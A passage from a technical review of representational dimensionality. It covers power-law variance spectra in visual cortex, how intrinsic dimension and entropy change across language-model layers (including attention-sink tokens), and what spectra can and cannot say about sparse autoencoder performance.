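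The participation ratio rose to 1.68 times what a 1/i law predicts because the first ten eigenvalues are closer to equal. In the preprint, Pospisil and Pillow therefore wrote that the dimensionality of V1 is much higher than previously thought. In the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), they describe a "substantially lower-dimensional representation" concentrated in the early dimensions. Both descriptions fit the same spectrum, but they rely on different measures of dimensionality.

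An exponent of 1.2 satisfies the smoothness bound whenever the images vary in more than ten dimensions. The mouse's code could therefore still be smooth, but its spectrum would decay faster than smoothness requires. Pospisil and Pillow add that noise, rather than smoothness, could explain the shape of the spectrum, because a steep spectrum can be the most efficient one when the input is noisy.

Even by their account, about 70 percent of the signal variance lies outside the first ten dimensions. They estimate that a model of V1 would need at least 350 image features to explain three quarters of the variance. The leading dimensions are not fully understood either. Classic models of V1, based on edges and stripes, explained up to half of the variance along some of the top ten dimensions but often less than a quarter along the very first.

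### A power law in human visual cortex

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. It can't resolve single neurons, but it covers the whole visual cortex. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed fMRI recordings of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs several times. The spectrum decayed as a power law from the first dimension to nearly the ten-thousandth.

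Their method resembles cross-validated PCA but adds a second check. They used one set of images to find directions along which the responses to two showings agreed, then measured the shared variance on images they held back. If the brain's responses were unrelated to the images, the result would average zero. As a control, they shuffled the image labels 5,000 times. The real signal was about ten times larger than the upper limits of the shuffled results over much of the range.

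They also averaged over groups of neighbouring dimensions, using larger groups further down the spectrum. Most minor dimensions are too faint to detect individually, but an average over many can be clearly above zero. The evidence for the faintest dimensions therefore applies only to groups and can't show what any particular dimension represents.

The same procedure can compare two people instead of two showings. Different brains have different voxels, so Gauthaman and colleagues first rotated one person's responses to line up with the other's, a technique called hyperalignment. Using 766 photographs that everyone had seen, they found shared variance over slightly more than two orders of magnitude. They expect more images to extend the range. A similar pattern appeared in a second fMRI dataset and in electrical recordings from monkeys.

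Conventional methods miss most of the shared dimensions. When Gauthaman and colleagues matched brains by anatomy alone, they detected only about ten. Representational similarity analysis, a standard way to compare brains with one another or with artificial networks, measures how similarly each system responds to the two images in every pair, then summarizes the comparison as a single correlation. High-variance dimensions dominate that correlation. Gauthaman and colleagues found that the method is sensitive to only a handful of dimensions and cannot distinguish a low-dimensional representation from a high-dimensional one. The dimensions that these conventional methods do detect look like broad, smooth gradients on the surface of the brain.

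The minor dimensions appear to have little of the variance. The fitted exponent for one participant was 1.6. If that held exactly over 10,000 dimensions, the first ten would have about 82 percent of the variance, and everything beyond the hundredth would have about 4 percent. These shares are rough, because the exponent depends on the estimator. Still, the conclusion that traditional methods miss "the vast majority of stimulus-related information" is more plausible as a statement about the number of dimensions than about variance.

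The exponent of 1.6 also doesn't show that human spectra decay faster than mouse spectra, because the two studies used different estimators. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* reports a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in both species, using the same kind of analysis for each. Activity changed gradually across the surface of the cortex along high-variance dimensions, and over short distances along low-variance ones.

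A power law may not be specific to vision either. Gauthaman and colleagues found a similar slope in a frontal region outside the visual system, although the signal there was about ten times weaker. They also point out that their data might fit a lognormal distribution, which looks much like a power law over a limited range.

### The case for a few dimensions

A short list of dimensions can still explain a good deal about visual cortex. *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes 66 dimensions derived from millions of human judgements about which objects are alike. People can interpret each dimension, so the list is something like a small SAE dictionary for vision. The dimensions predicted fMRI responses to thousands of object images throughout the visual system, and explained them better than object categories did. But they came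 from one kind of judgement about objects, so there is no reason to expect them to cover everything visual cortex represents.

Chen and Bonner (2025) make a stronger case for few dimensions in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined more than 200,000 principal components from image networks with different designs, training tasks and starting weights. They measured how well each component could be predicted from other networks and from human brain activity. Most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain, but a small number appeared in nearly every network and matched the brain closely. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these universal dimensions barely lowered its similarity to the brain.

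These findings conflict less than they seem to, and Bonner is an author on both sides. If similarity measures respond mainly to a handful of leading dimensions, removing the rest will hardly change the score, whether or not the brain shares them. The predictions for individual components don't have this problem, but they used only 872 images, which may be too few to detect faint shared dimensions.

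An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that findings of low and high dimensionality can be compatible, because a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can span many linear ones. Gauthaman and colleagues, who used linear methods, also say that a nonlinear description of the same responses might need fewer dimensions.

### Do higher-dimensional networks predict cortex better?

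Researchers often judge an image network as a model of the brain by fitting a linear regression from its activations to recorded neural responses, then testing the predictions on new images. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with higher-dimensional activations tended to predict visual cortex responses better. We should expect some relation of this kind, because a linear regression can't account for all the variance in the neural responses if the activations use fewer dimensions than the responses do.

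Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, showed that the spectrum is only half of the explanation. They wrote the regression's error as a sum over the network's principal components:

error = Σ Wᵢ · Eᵢ

Wᵢ is the share of the neural responses' variance that lies along the i-th component. Eᵢ measures how much of that share the regression fails to learn, and it depends only on the eigenvalues and the number of training images. The regression needs fewer images to learn a component with a large eigenvalue. Two networks with identical spectra can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict neural responses, if those responses lie mostly along components with large eigenvalues in one network and small eigenvalues in the other.

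The formula closely matched the measured errors for 516 stages of 32 image networks. Canatar and colleagues then combined the eigenvalues from one stage of a network with the alignment from another to see which explained the differences in error. Early stages were better at predicting V1, mainly because of their eigenvalues. Late stages were better at predicting the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, mainly because of their alignment. Trained networks also predicted better than untrained ones because their alignment was better.

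Models of hearing gave a similar result. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, dimensionality correlated with how well a model predicted brain responses but did not explain the differences between models. In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object to selecting networks for high regression scores. They argue that this practice has mostly led researchers to rediscover general properties of linear regression. On that view, high-dimensional activations might score well because they give the regression more independent predictors, even if the network is not especially brain-like.

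### Differences between visual areas

Gauthaman and colleagues found similar spectra in the early visual areas V1, V2, V3 and V4, with the slope decreasing only slightly from V1 to V4. Ghosh and colleagues used the same collection of brain recordings but also examined later areas. There they found the poor power-law fits mentioned earlier, including in parts of the temporal lobe and two areas near the hippocampus. Weak signal could partly explain these poor fits, but effective rank also rose steadily from early to late areas, with a correlation of 0.69.

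Where the fit was good, they estimated an exponent close to 1, whereas Gauthaman and colleagues estimated 1.6. The two teams used different estimators and did not analyse exactly the same regions.

Ghosh and colleagues think that areas lose the power law when they specialise. They tested this by training an artificial network on unlabelled photographs, and its activations followed a power law. Further training to name the objects in the images improved its accuracy by at least 5 percent, but the power law no longer fit well. The task a network learns can therefore change the shape of its spectrum even when the architecture stays the same, although results from one kind of network can't establish that the brain works this way.

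### What the minor dimensions are worth

Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that keeping only the leading dimensions of a power-law spectrum loses a non-negligible amount of information about the images, whatever the cutoff. Responses to the same photograph may be consistent across days and people even along a dimension with very little variance. A perfect explanation of the first ten dimensions would therefore be an incomplete account of what the visual cortex represents.

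If a dimension responds consistently when the same images are shown again, the images drive it, but later brain areas could still ignore it. Its variance, if low, can't settle whether those areas use it either. *Representation Biases* warns neuroscientists that trained networks represent some features much more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how complex a feature is or how common it is in the data. Language models' representations, for example, tend to consist mostly of linear features, although the models also weakly represent many nonlinear ones. If brains have similar biases, ranking dimensions by variance would place complex features towards the bottom, including some that the brain needs.

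## How dimensionality changes across the layers of a language model

Estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to peak in the middle layers of a language model or somewhat before them, while some linear measures of dimension are lowest in roughly the same layers. These results conflict partly because the measures differ and partly because the studies included different tokens. The choice of tokens matters because a few have activations with norms so large that they dominate the spectrum.

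### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Valeriani and co-authors (2023) estimated intrinsic dimension layer by layer, mostly in transformers trained on images and proteins, with a preliminary look at one language model. Their estimates rose to an early peak, fell, and sometimes rose again. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studies five open language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia. All five have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

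The study used 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, and kept only the last token's activation at each layer. A token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last one can represent the whole passage. Each dimensionality estimate used 10,000 passages and the Gride estimator, with a neighbourhood size at which the result was stable.

The estimates were on the order of tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, but only OLMo's was as high as its first.

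The peak seems to depend on what the models have learned. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each collection before cutting it into passages, which destroys grammar and meaning but preserves word frequencies. The dimensionality estimates for this text stayed low at every layer, so word frequencies alone can't explain the peak. Untrained models had no peak, and Pythia's peak grew taller and sharper during training.

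Passages that are neighbours at the peak are usually far apart in the first layer, so the model has regrouped them by something other than their surface form. Small classifiers trained on the activations to detect syntax and meaning did poorly before the peak and fairly well from the peak onward. Valeriani and co-authors had instead suggested that models process meaning in the valley after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, though they compared only five models.

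*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN estimates for six smaller models from three families. Each model's highest estimate was between about 19 and 22, although the activation vectors ranged from 768 to 2,048 components. In GPT-2, the estimate then fell towards the last layer. The similar maximums could reflect a property of language models, but they could also come partly from the estimator, because TwoNN underestimates by more as the true dimension rises.

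### The dip in entropy

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly the token representations of a single prompt spread over different directions. Their measure is an entropy equal to the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of the effective rank, computed without centring.

In Pythia-410M, the entropy dipped strongly in the middle layers and then recovered. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it deepened during training. Training therefore raises the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's middle layers while lowering their entropy. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout its layers. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far, entropy varied less across layers than in Pythia.

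Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to the training objective. Training a model to predict the next token encourages it to discard details that don't help with that prediction, whereas BERT is trained to fill in missing words using the rest of the sentence. An image model trained to predict the next patch had a similar dip. They also measured entropy after each step within a layer and found that most of the drop occurred when a block's output was added to the residual stream. The blocks' own outputs were only mildly compressed.

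### Tokens with enormous activations

A second explanation for the dip does not involve any loss of detail. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connect the dip to the first token, whose activation vector can be thousands of times as long in the middle layers as in the early ones. This token is usually an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads direct most of their attention to it even though it has little to do with the content.

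A single long activation forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let q, between 0 and 1, be the average squared cosine of the angle between the first activation and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Along the direction of the first activation, the squared components of all tokens add up to M + qR. The leading direction has at least that much, so its share of the total is at least

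(M + qR) / (M + R)

If M is much larger than R, this share is close to 1 whatever the other activations are. Suppose a prompt has 1,001 tokens whose activations are all perpendicular to one another, and the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The first token then accounts for 99.9 percent of the total. Without centring, the participation ratio is 1.002 and the effective rank is 1.015. Leaving out that token raises both to 1,000. Even if the first activation is only 100 times as long, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 2.5. Centring would hardly help, since one token in a thousand barely moves the mean.

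Under the formula, the dip also depends on prompt length, because each added token increases R. An activation 100 times as long as the others accounts for 99 percent of the total in a 100-token prompt and 91 percent in the 1,001-token prompt.

TwoNN is much less sensitive to such a token. Each token contributes one ratio of neighbour distances, so a very remote token changes about one ratio in a thousand. The sample used by Cheng and colleagues did not include the first token.

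Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in six models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school maths problems. Changes in the length of the first token's vector from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In Pythia-410M, the calculated upper limit on the entropy was well above the measured value in the early layers but almost equal to it in the middle ones. The pattern held for code, prose and harder maths, and in models with up to 120 billion parameters.

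In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) traced the long activations through Llama 2 7B. The MLP block of layer 2 lengthens the first token's activation from about 3.5 to 932. Layers 3 to 30 leave it almost unchanged, and layer 31 cancels it. A few later tokens, such as the first full stop, also develop very long activations. All of these activations point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs, so together they add only about one dimension. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that the long activations appear within one layer.

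This account fits several of Skean and colleagues' observations. Once a block adds a very long vector to the residual stream, that vector stays in the stream at every later layer, even if the later blocks' outputs are varied. Wang and colleagues report no tokens with such long vectors in BERT-like models, which also had no entropy dip. They suspect that one-directional attention helps cause these tokens.

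### What happens without those tokens

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the long activation in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first-layer MLP block's contribution to the first token. The first token's activation then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the attention sinks disappeared. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5, compared with 0.02 in the intact model. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long activation in more than one stage, and the dip in entropy vanished only when the researchers blocked every stage.

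This shows that the long activations cause the dip, but SAEs are used to explain the original model, not the altered one. When Wang and colleagues removed the component that triggers the long activations in Llama 2 7B, the scale of the final outputs became abnormal and the generated text was poor.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* leaves the model unchanged and instead rescales all activations to the same length before measuring their dimensionality. This shows that the ordinary tokens in Qwen3-0.6B's middle layer vary in hundreds of directions that the unscaled measure misses.

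The choice of tokens may also explain why two studies disagree about Llama 3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with huge middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers. Llama 3 8B needed hundreds of components at every depth, and its largest single activation value was only 30 to 40. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found first-token activations with very large norms in almost all of its layers. The results are compatible if *Model Internal Sleuthing* left the first token out of its sample.

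Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a phase in which the model compresses information. They note that simple classifiers trained on activations do best at 25 to 75 percent of the model's depth, and argue that compression makes categories easier to separate. But their theorem concerns only the share of one direction, and it holds even if the remaining tokens vary as much as possible. The long activations may still restrict later layers indirectly, by absorbing attention that would otherwise mix information between ordinary tokens.

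### Different measures on the same activations

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, computed intrinsic and linear dimension from the same activations, taken at the last token of each of 10,000 passages of 20 words. They also measured how well each layer predicted the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts, then correlated that score with each kind of dimensionality across layers.

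| Model | Intrinsic dimension | Components for 99% of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| OPT 13B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.05 |

In the OPT models, all three measures rise and fall across layers with the quality of the brain predictions, so they must follow broadly similar patterns. A linear measure therefore doesn't have to fall where intrinsic dimension peaks. Schulte and Rügamer's finding that intrinsic dimension and spectral entropy move together across layers supports this.

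In Pythia 6.9B only the participation ratio departs from the pattern, which a dominant direction could explain. If one direction had 90 percent of the variance, the participation ratio could not exceed 1.24 however the rest was spread, but reaching 99 percent of the variance would still require many of the remaining components. In some models, the first token of a passage can have a very long activation, and so can a full stop. Using only last tokens excludes the first token, but some passages end in a full stop.

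### Participation ratio and spectral exponent by depth

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine 12-layer models that differed only in their random initialization. Each was about the size of GPT-2 small and had 768-dimensional activations. In the five usable models, the participation ratio fell to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer.

This dip is too mild for one direction to dominate the variance, since a participation ratio of ten means that no direction can account for more than 32 percent of it. The late rise coincides with the layers where the prediction forms. On average, the model's final choice of next token became its top candidate and remained so from layer 9.2 onward. For 39 percent of tokens, this happened only at the last layer.

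The middle layers' participation ratio can change substantially without an obvious effect on performance. Oskin trained some models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the final prediction. This cut the average participation ratio in the first phase of the network from about 25 to 14, while accuracy on standard tests stayed near normal. Inserting a fixed rotation between two layers during training instead roughly doubled the ratio, again at normal quality. A very low ratio can still be a warning sign, since one failed model had a ratio between one and five in its early layers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes similar collapses in failed training runs, though it measures a table with one vector per token at each layer, not activations in context. In successful runs, that table's participation ratio was at least 75.8 at every depth.

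Few papers report the spectral exponent by layer. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted power laws to activation spectra before and after training, and found that s rises with depth and falls during training. The relevant values of s are about 1.2 to 1.3. By this measure, the early layers are the most high-dimensional because their spectra decay most slowly. Oskin's models had their highest participation ratio at the last layer, so the two studies disagree about where dimensionality is greatest. They used different models, and the exponent also depends on the fitting range. Because of this dependence on range, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), which follows spectra through image networks, compares layers only within one fixed range.

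### Changes during training

A layer's profile also changes during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints from different stages. They computed s and the effective rank from eigenvalues, mostly for the last token at the last layer.

The dimensionality went through three phases, although the prediction error fell almost steadily. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still warming up. Then the effective rank grew two- to threefold and s fell, as the models learned to reproduce short word sequences from their training data. Finally, the effective rank fell and s rose, and the models became much better at factual questions that depend on longer context. OLMo-2 7B went through further rounds of expansion and contraction. The same three phases appeared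 at intermediate layers. Comparing only the start and end of training, as in the study of momentum schedules, would miss these reversals.

Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear model trained to sort inputs into classes. Frequent classes separate first, along the strongest directions. The representation then expands until the rare classes begin to separate. If there are fewer dimensions than classes, the rare classes have to reuse directions that are already strong, and the strongest directions grow fastest, so the representation contracts. The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for every class. Language models meet both conditions for contraction, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions.

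Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, changes the spectrum again. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its three stages. The effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers, rose again while it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more maths problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. This suggests that lower rank goes with less varied answers, though the evidence is only a correlation. A profile measured on a base model may therefore not hold for the assistant made from it.

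The same paper tests how much the highest-variance directions matter. When the researchers kept only the top 10 in Pythia-1B's activations, the model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 84 to 23 percent, about chance. Keeping the top 50 gave 32 percent, but removing the top 10 left accuracy at 85 percent. The pattern was the same in OLMo-2 7B, which started at 97 percent. A direction's variance is therefore a poor guide to whether these answers depend on it.

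### The quality of the power-law fit

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, conclude that how well a power law fits a layer's spectrum, measured by r², is more informative about the layer than how close the exponent is to 1. The r² is the same for singular values and eigenvalues, because squaring the values only doubles the slope of the fitted line.

One index is meant to pick the best layer of a model for training a classifier without trying every layer. It combines fit quality, effective rank, intrinsic dimension, a measure of how uneven the spectrum is, and a preference for fairly late layers. Across 383 comparisons on BERT-like models, the chosen layer beat the last layer by an average of 1.20 percentage points. Without the fit-quality term, the gain fell to 0.72 points. Choosing layers by effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, while using only the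 participation ratio or only intrinsic dimension did worse than always taking the last layer.

These results show that fit quality is useful, but not that it is more useful than the exponent, because none of the tested variations replaces one with the other. It is also unclear whether the index rewards good or poor fits. The formula favours layers that fit a power law badly, but a table in the paper describes the term as rewarding low error. A preference for poor fits would be consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' suggestion that networks lose the power law as they specialise. For models that predict the next token, the whole index gained only 0.11 points. Its target is classification accuracy, which may have little to do with how well an SAE can reconstruct a layer.

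### Which layers count as high-dimensional

| Measure | Tokens | Highest | Lowest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Last token of each passage | About layers 7 to 20 of 32, later in OPT | First few layers, and those between the two peaks | Cheng and colleagues |
| Entropy, uncentred | All tokens, including the first | Early and late layers | Roughly 20 to 85 percent of the depth | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
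| Participation ratio | Tokens throughout the text | Last layer | Middle layers | Oskin |
| Spectral exponent | Not comparable with the others | Early layers, where s is small | Late layers, where s is large | *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* |

If high-dimensional layers are harder to decompose, SAEs should do worst in the middle layers when dimensionality is measured by intrinsic dimension. They should do worst in the last layer of Oskin's models when it is measured by participation ratio, and best in the late layers when it is measured by the spectral exponent. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the SAE results could find support for almost any pattern.

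Long activations can also create a false link between dimensionality and SAE error. They lower linear dimensionality, and they make reconstruction look better when error is measured as the total squared error divided by the total squared length of all activations. In the 1,001-token example, a dictionary that reproduced only the first token would have an error of 0.1 percent. The layer would look low-dimensional and easy to decompose, even though the other 1,000 tokens were spread over 1,000 dimensions and the dictionary had captured none of them. A fair test has to exclude such tokens from both measurements or give every token equal weight.

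## What the variance spectrum can and cannot say about sparse coding

When a layer's spectrum decays slowly, any fixed set of k directions misses much of the variance, so one might expect an SAE to do badly there. The first k principal components capture the most variance of any such set, so the share they miss is a natural first estimate of SAE error. The table gives that share for a layer with 1,000 dimensions whose spectrum follows an exact power law.

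| Spectral exponent s | Variance outside the top 32 components | Variance outside the top 128 components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 97% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 66% |
| 1 | 46% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.4% |

At s = 0.5, even 128 directions miss two thirds of the variance, while at s = 2 the first 32 miss almost nothing.

This estimate assumes that the same 32 directions are used for every token, as in principal component analysis. An SAE instead selects 32 directions for each token from a much larger dictionary. A dictionary of 16,384 directions has about 10^99 possible sets of 32.

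### The tail as an upper limit

The figures in the table are still upper bounds on the error of the best possible SAE. A dictionary can contain the first 32 principal components, each in both directions because most SAEs allow only positive strengths. With those 64 directions and k = 32, an SAE can reproduce the principal-component reconstruction exactly. The best possible SAE therefore leaves at most 2 percent of the variance unexplained at s = 2 and at most 46 percent at s = 1, regardless of the data's other properties.

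Fast decay in the variance spectrum guarantees that a low error is possible, because the spectrum sets an upper limit on the lowest achievable error. When decay is slow, that limit is high, and the lowest achievable error could be anywhere below it.

Real SAEs move towards this kind of solution when k is large. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found many dictionary directions that were active on a large share of tokens at k = 512, and some SAEs had them from about k = 256. At k = 512, the reconstruction error also depended much less on width, and the directions seemed noticeably harder to interpret. A layer with a variance spectrum that decays quickly could therefore have a low reconstruction error and still gain little from sparse coding.

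### Two datasets with nearly the same spectrum

Suppose we draw 16,384 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and make each data point by adding 32 of them, chosen at random, each with coefficient 1. Because the directions are random, the variance is spread almost evenly. The largest eigenvalue is only about 2.7 times the smallest, the participation ratio is about 942, and the top 32 principal components miss about 95 percent of the variance. Yet a dictionary made of the original 16,384 directions reproduces every point exactly with k = 32.

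An SAE also has to find the right 32 directions for each point, which is harder than having them in the dictionary. Here the overlaps are small enough for a simple encoder to find nearly all of the right ones. If it scores each direction by its dot product with the point, active directions score about 1 and inactive ones about 0, each give or take 0.18. On average, the 32 highest-scoring directions include about 31 of the active ones.

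In the second dataset, every coordinate is an independent Gaussian number with the same variance. The spectrum is flat and the participation ratio is 1,000, but no dictionary of this size does well. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, proved a lower limit on the error that holds for every dictionary of a given width. With d for the number of dimensions and J for the number of ways to choose k directions from the dictionary, the unexplained share of the variance is at least

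J^(−2/(d−k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) · (1 − k/d)

They did not work out the limit for dictionaries as wide as an SAE's. Substituting d = 1,000, k = 32 and 16,384 directions gives factors of 0.62, 0.89 and 0.97, so at least 54 percent of the variance stays unexplained. With d = 768, the minimum is 45 percent.

The number of available subspaces sets the limit. Any 32 directions span a 32-dimensional subspace, and a random Gaussian point typically has 97 percent of its squared length outside it. The chance that a given subspace leaves only 56 percent outside is about 1 in 10^99. With about 10^99 subspaces, a typical point might have one that fits this well, but it is very unlikely to have one that fits much better. Finding the best fit would also take a perfect search through all the subspaces for every point, which no SAE encoder does.

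The spectrum can't separate the two cases because it contains only variances. A Gaussian distribution's mean and covariance determine everything about it, including how well the best dictionary can decompose it. Other distributions can have the same covariance and be much easier to decompose. Giving the Gaussian data the same covariance matrix as the sparse data would hardly change the 54 percent.

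The spectrum of sparse data can also change while the same features stay active at the same strengths. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that multiplying a sparse sum by a matrix gives another sparse sum. If x = Dz, then Wx = (WD)z. A suitable W can turn the flat spectrum above into one with s = 0.5, 1 or 2 by stretching some directions and shrinking others. In each case, 32 directions from a dictionary of 16,384 still describe each vector exactly.

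### Widening a dictionary for noise

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with k = 32 and found a width exponent of about 0.04. On GPT-2 small activations, which have the same number of dimensions, the exponent was about 0.26. Ignoring any error floor, a 64-fold increase in width would remove about 15 percent of the error on the noise and about 66 percent on the activations.

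The formula of Fletcher and colleagues also bounds how much a wider dictionary can help. For a wide dictionary, their lower limit falls with width, with an exponent of about 2k/(d − k), or 0.087 for these values. The trained SAEs improved less than half as fast. The exponent rises with k and falls with d, so for dense noise, dimensionality does predict how much a wider dictionary will help.

However, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of sparsity from that of the spectrum. The description suggests that the noise had equal variance in every direction. If so, its spectrum was flat, unlike that of GPT-2 small, and this difference could explain some of the gap between 0.04 and 0.26. A stricter control would use Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix as the activations. The two spectra would then be identical, so any remaining gap would have to come from structure that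 the spectrum doesn't capture.

A wide enough dictionary makes any data look sparse. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, studied dictionaries whose width grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their method picks the direction closest to a point, then the direction closest to what is left over, and so on. They proved that this method is asymptotically as good as any other, with an error of about n^(−2k/d) when it picks k of n directions in d dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions with k = 32, getting the error on Gaussian noise down to 10 percent would take more than 10^15 directions, while the largest SAE mentioned so far has 34 million.

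Such a dictionary would also explain nothing, because the noise has no structure. Gao and colleagues likewise call the perfect reconstruction of an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 "completely structure-less and uninteresting". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the wide limit for SAEs with a penalty on total strength. As the dictionary widens, it divides the data into finer categories until every ray of data from the origin has its own direction. The training objective causes this division, so it can occur whether or not the model uses those categories.

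### Dense variation within a concept

A real layer could contain both kinds of data at once. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that an SAE would then keep the simple part of a concept and lose the rest. Their example is text in which a model reasons step by step. They represent its activation as the sum of two parts:

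h = a · v + b · g

The first part is a cue of strength a along a single direction v, such as one for the word "wait", which often occurs in reasoning. The second part is Gaussian, has typical length b, and spreads evenly over m other dimensions. It stands for everything that varies between equivalent pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps.

If the dictionary is perfect, with one direction for the cue and one for each of the other dimensions, any loss must come from requiring sparsity. A penalty on the sum of the strengths lowers each strength by a fixed amount and sets those below that amount to zero. The cue survives because all its strength is in one direction. The rest is spread over m directions, with a typical strength of only b/√m in each, so the penalty removes more of it as m grows.

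For example, suppose the two parts are equally large and the penalty reduces the cue's strength by 10 percent. If the other part is spread over 10 dimensions, about 59 percent of its squared length survives. If the same squared length is spread over 1,000 dimensions, less than 0.2 percent survives.

TopK has a milder version of the problem. In 1,000 Gaussian dimensions of equal variance, the 32 largest coordinates contain about 20 percent of the squared length on average. Ma and colleagues prove a looser upper bound, which is 55 percent here but approaches zero if the number of dimensions grows while k stays fixed. For the share to stay constant, k must grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions.

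The main question is whether variation within a concept is Gaussian. The theorem assumes this kind of dense variation but doesn't show that language models have it. If each piece of reasoning combines a few choices from a long list of phrasings and steps, the variation is sparse, and a wide enough dictionary could capture it. Ma and colleagues call their model "intentionally simplified" and use it to motivate their experiments.

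Those experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, the researchers took the SAE features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated between 45 and 90 percent of these features. The researchers tested the rest with counterexamples written by a language model, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but switched the feature off, and no feature passed all the tests.

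This fits the theory but has other possible explanations. Selecting features by how well they separate two kinds of text favours recurring words whether or not the theory is right. The experiments also tested features one at a time, so information about reasoning could still be spread across many of them.

### SAEs on random transformers

If SAEs reconstruct activations much better than Gaussian noise, the activations must have structure that the noise lacks, but the model may not have learned that structure in training. Heap and colleagues tested whether training was responsible, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the residual streams of trained models and of models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In one version they randomized all the weights, and in another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors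 that represent each token before the first layer. They also tested the models' original weights from before training.

The control was the trained model run with fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time it occurred. SAEs reconstructed this control far worse in many settings. In many settings, SAEs reconstructed the random models about as well as the trained ones, and automated scores for how easily a language model could explain the features were often similar too.

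The control suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. Text draws on a limited vocabulary, and even in a random network the activation depends on which token is present, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning directions for particular tokens. Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

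A random network may also make data look sparser. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues compared sparse data with Gaussian data of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the sparse data equally well. After both datasets passed through a small random network, this difference mostly disappeared because the Gaussian data had become easier to reconstruct. The same effect should make the noise control easier to reconstruct in later layers of the full transformers, but the control's reconstruction error tended to rise with depth. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

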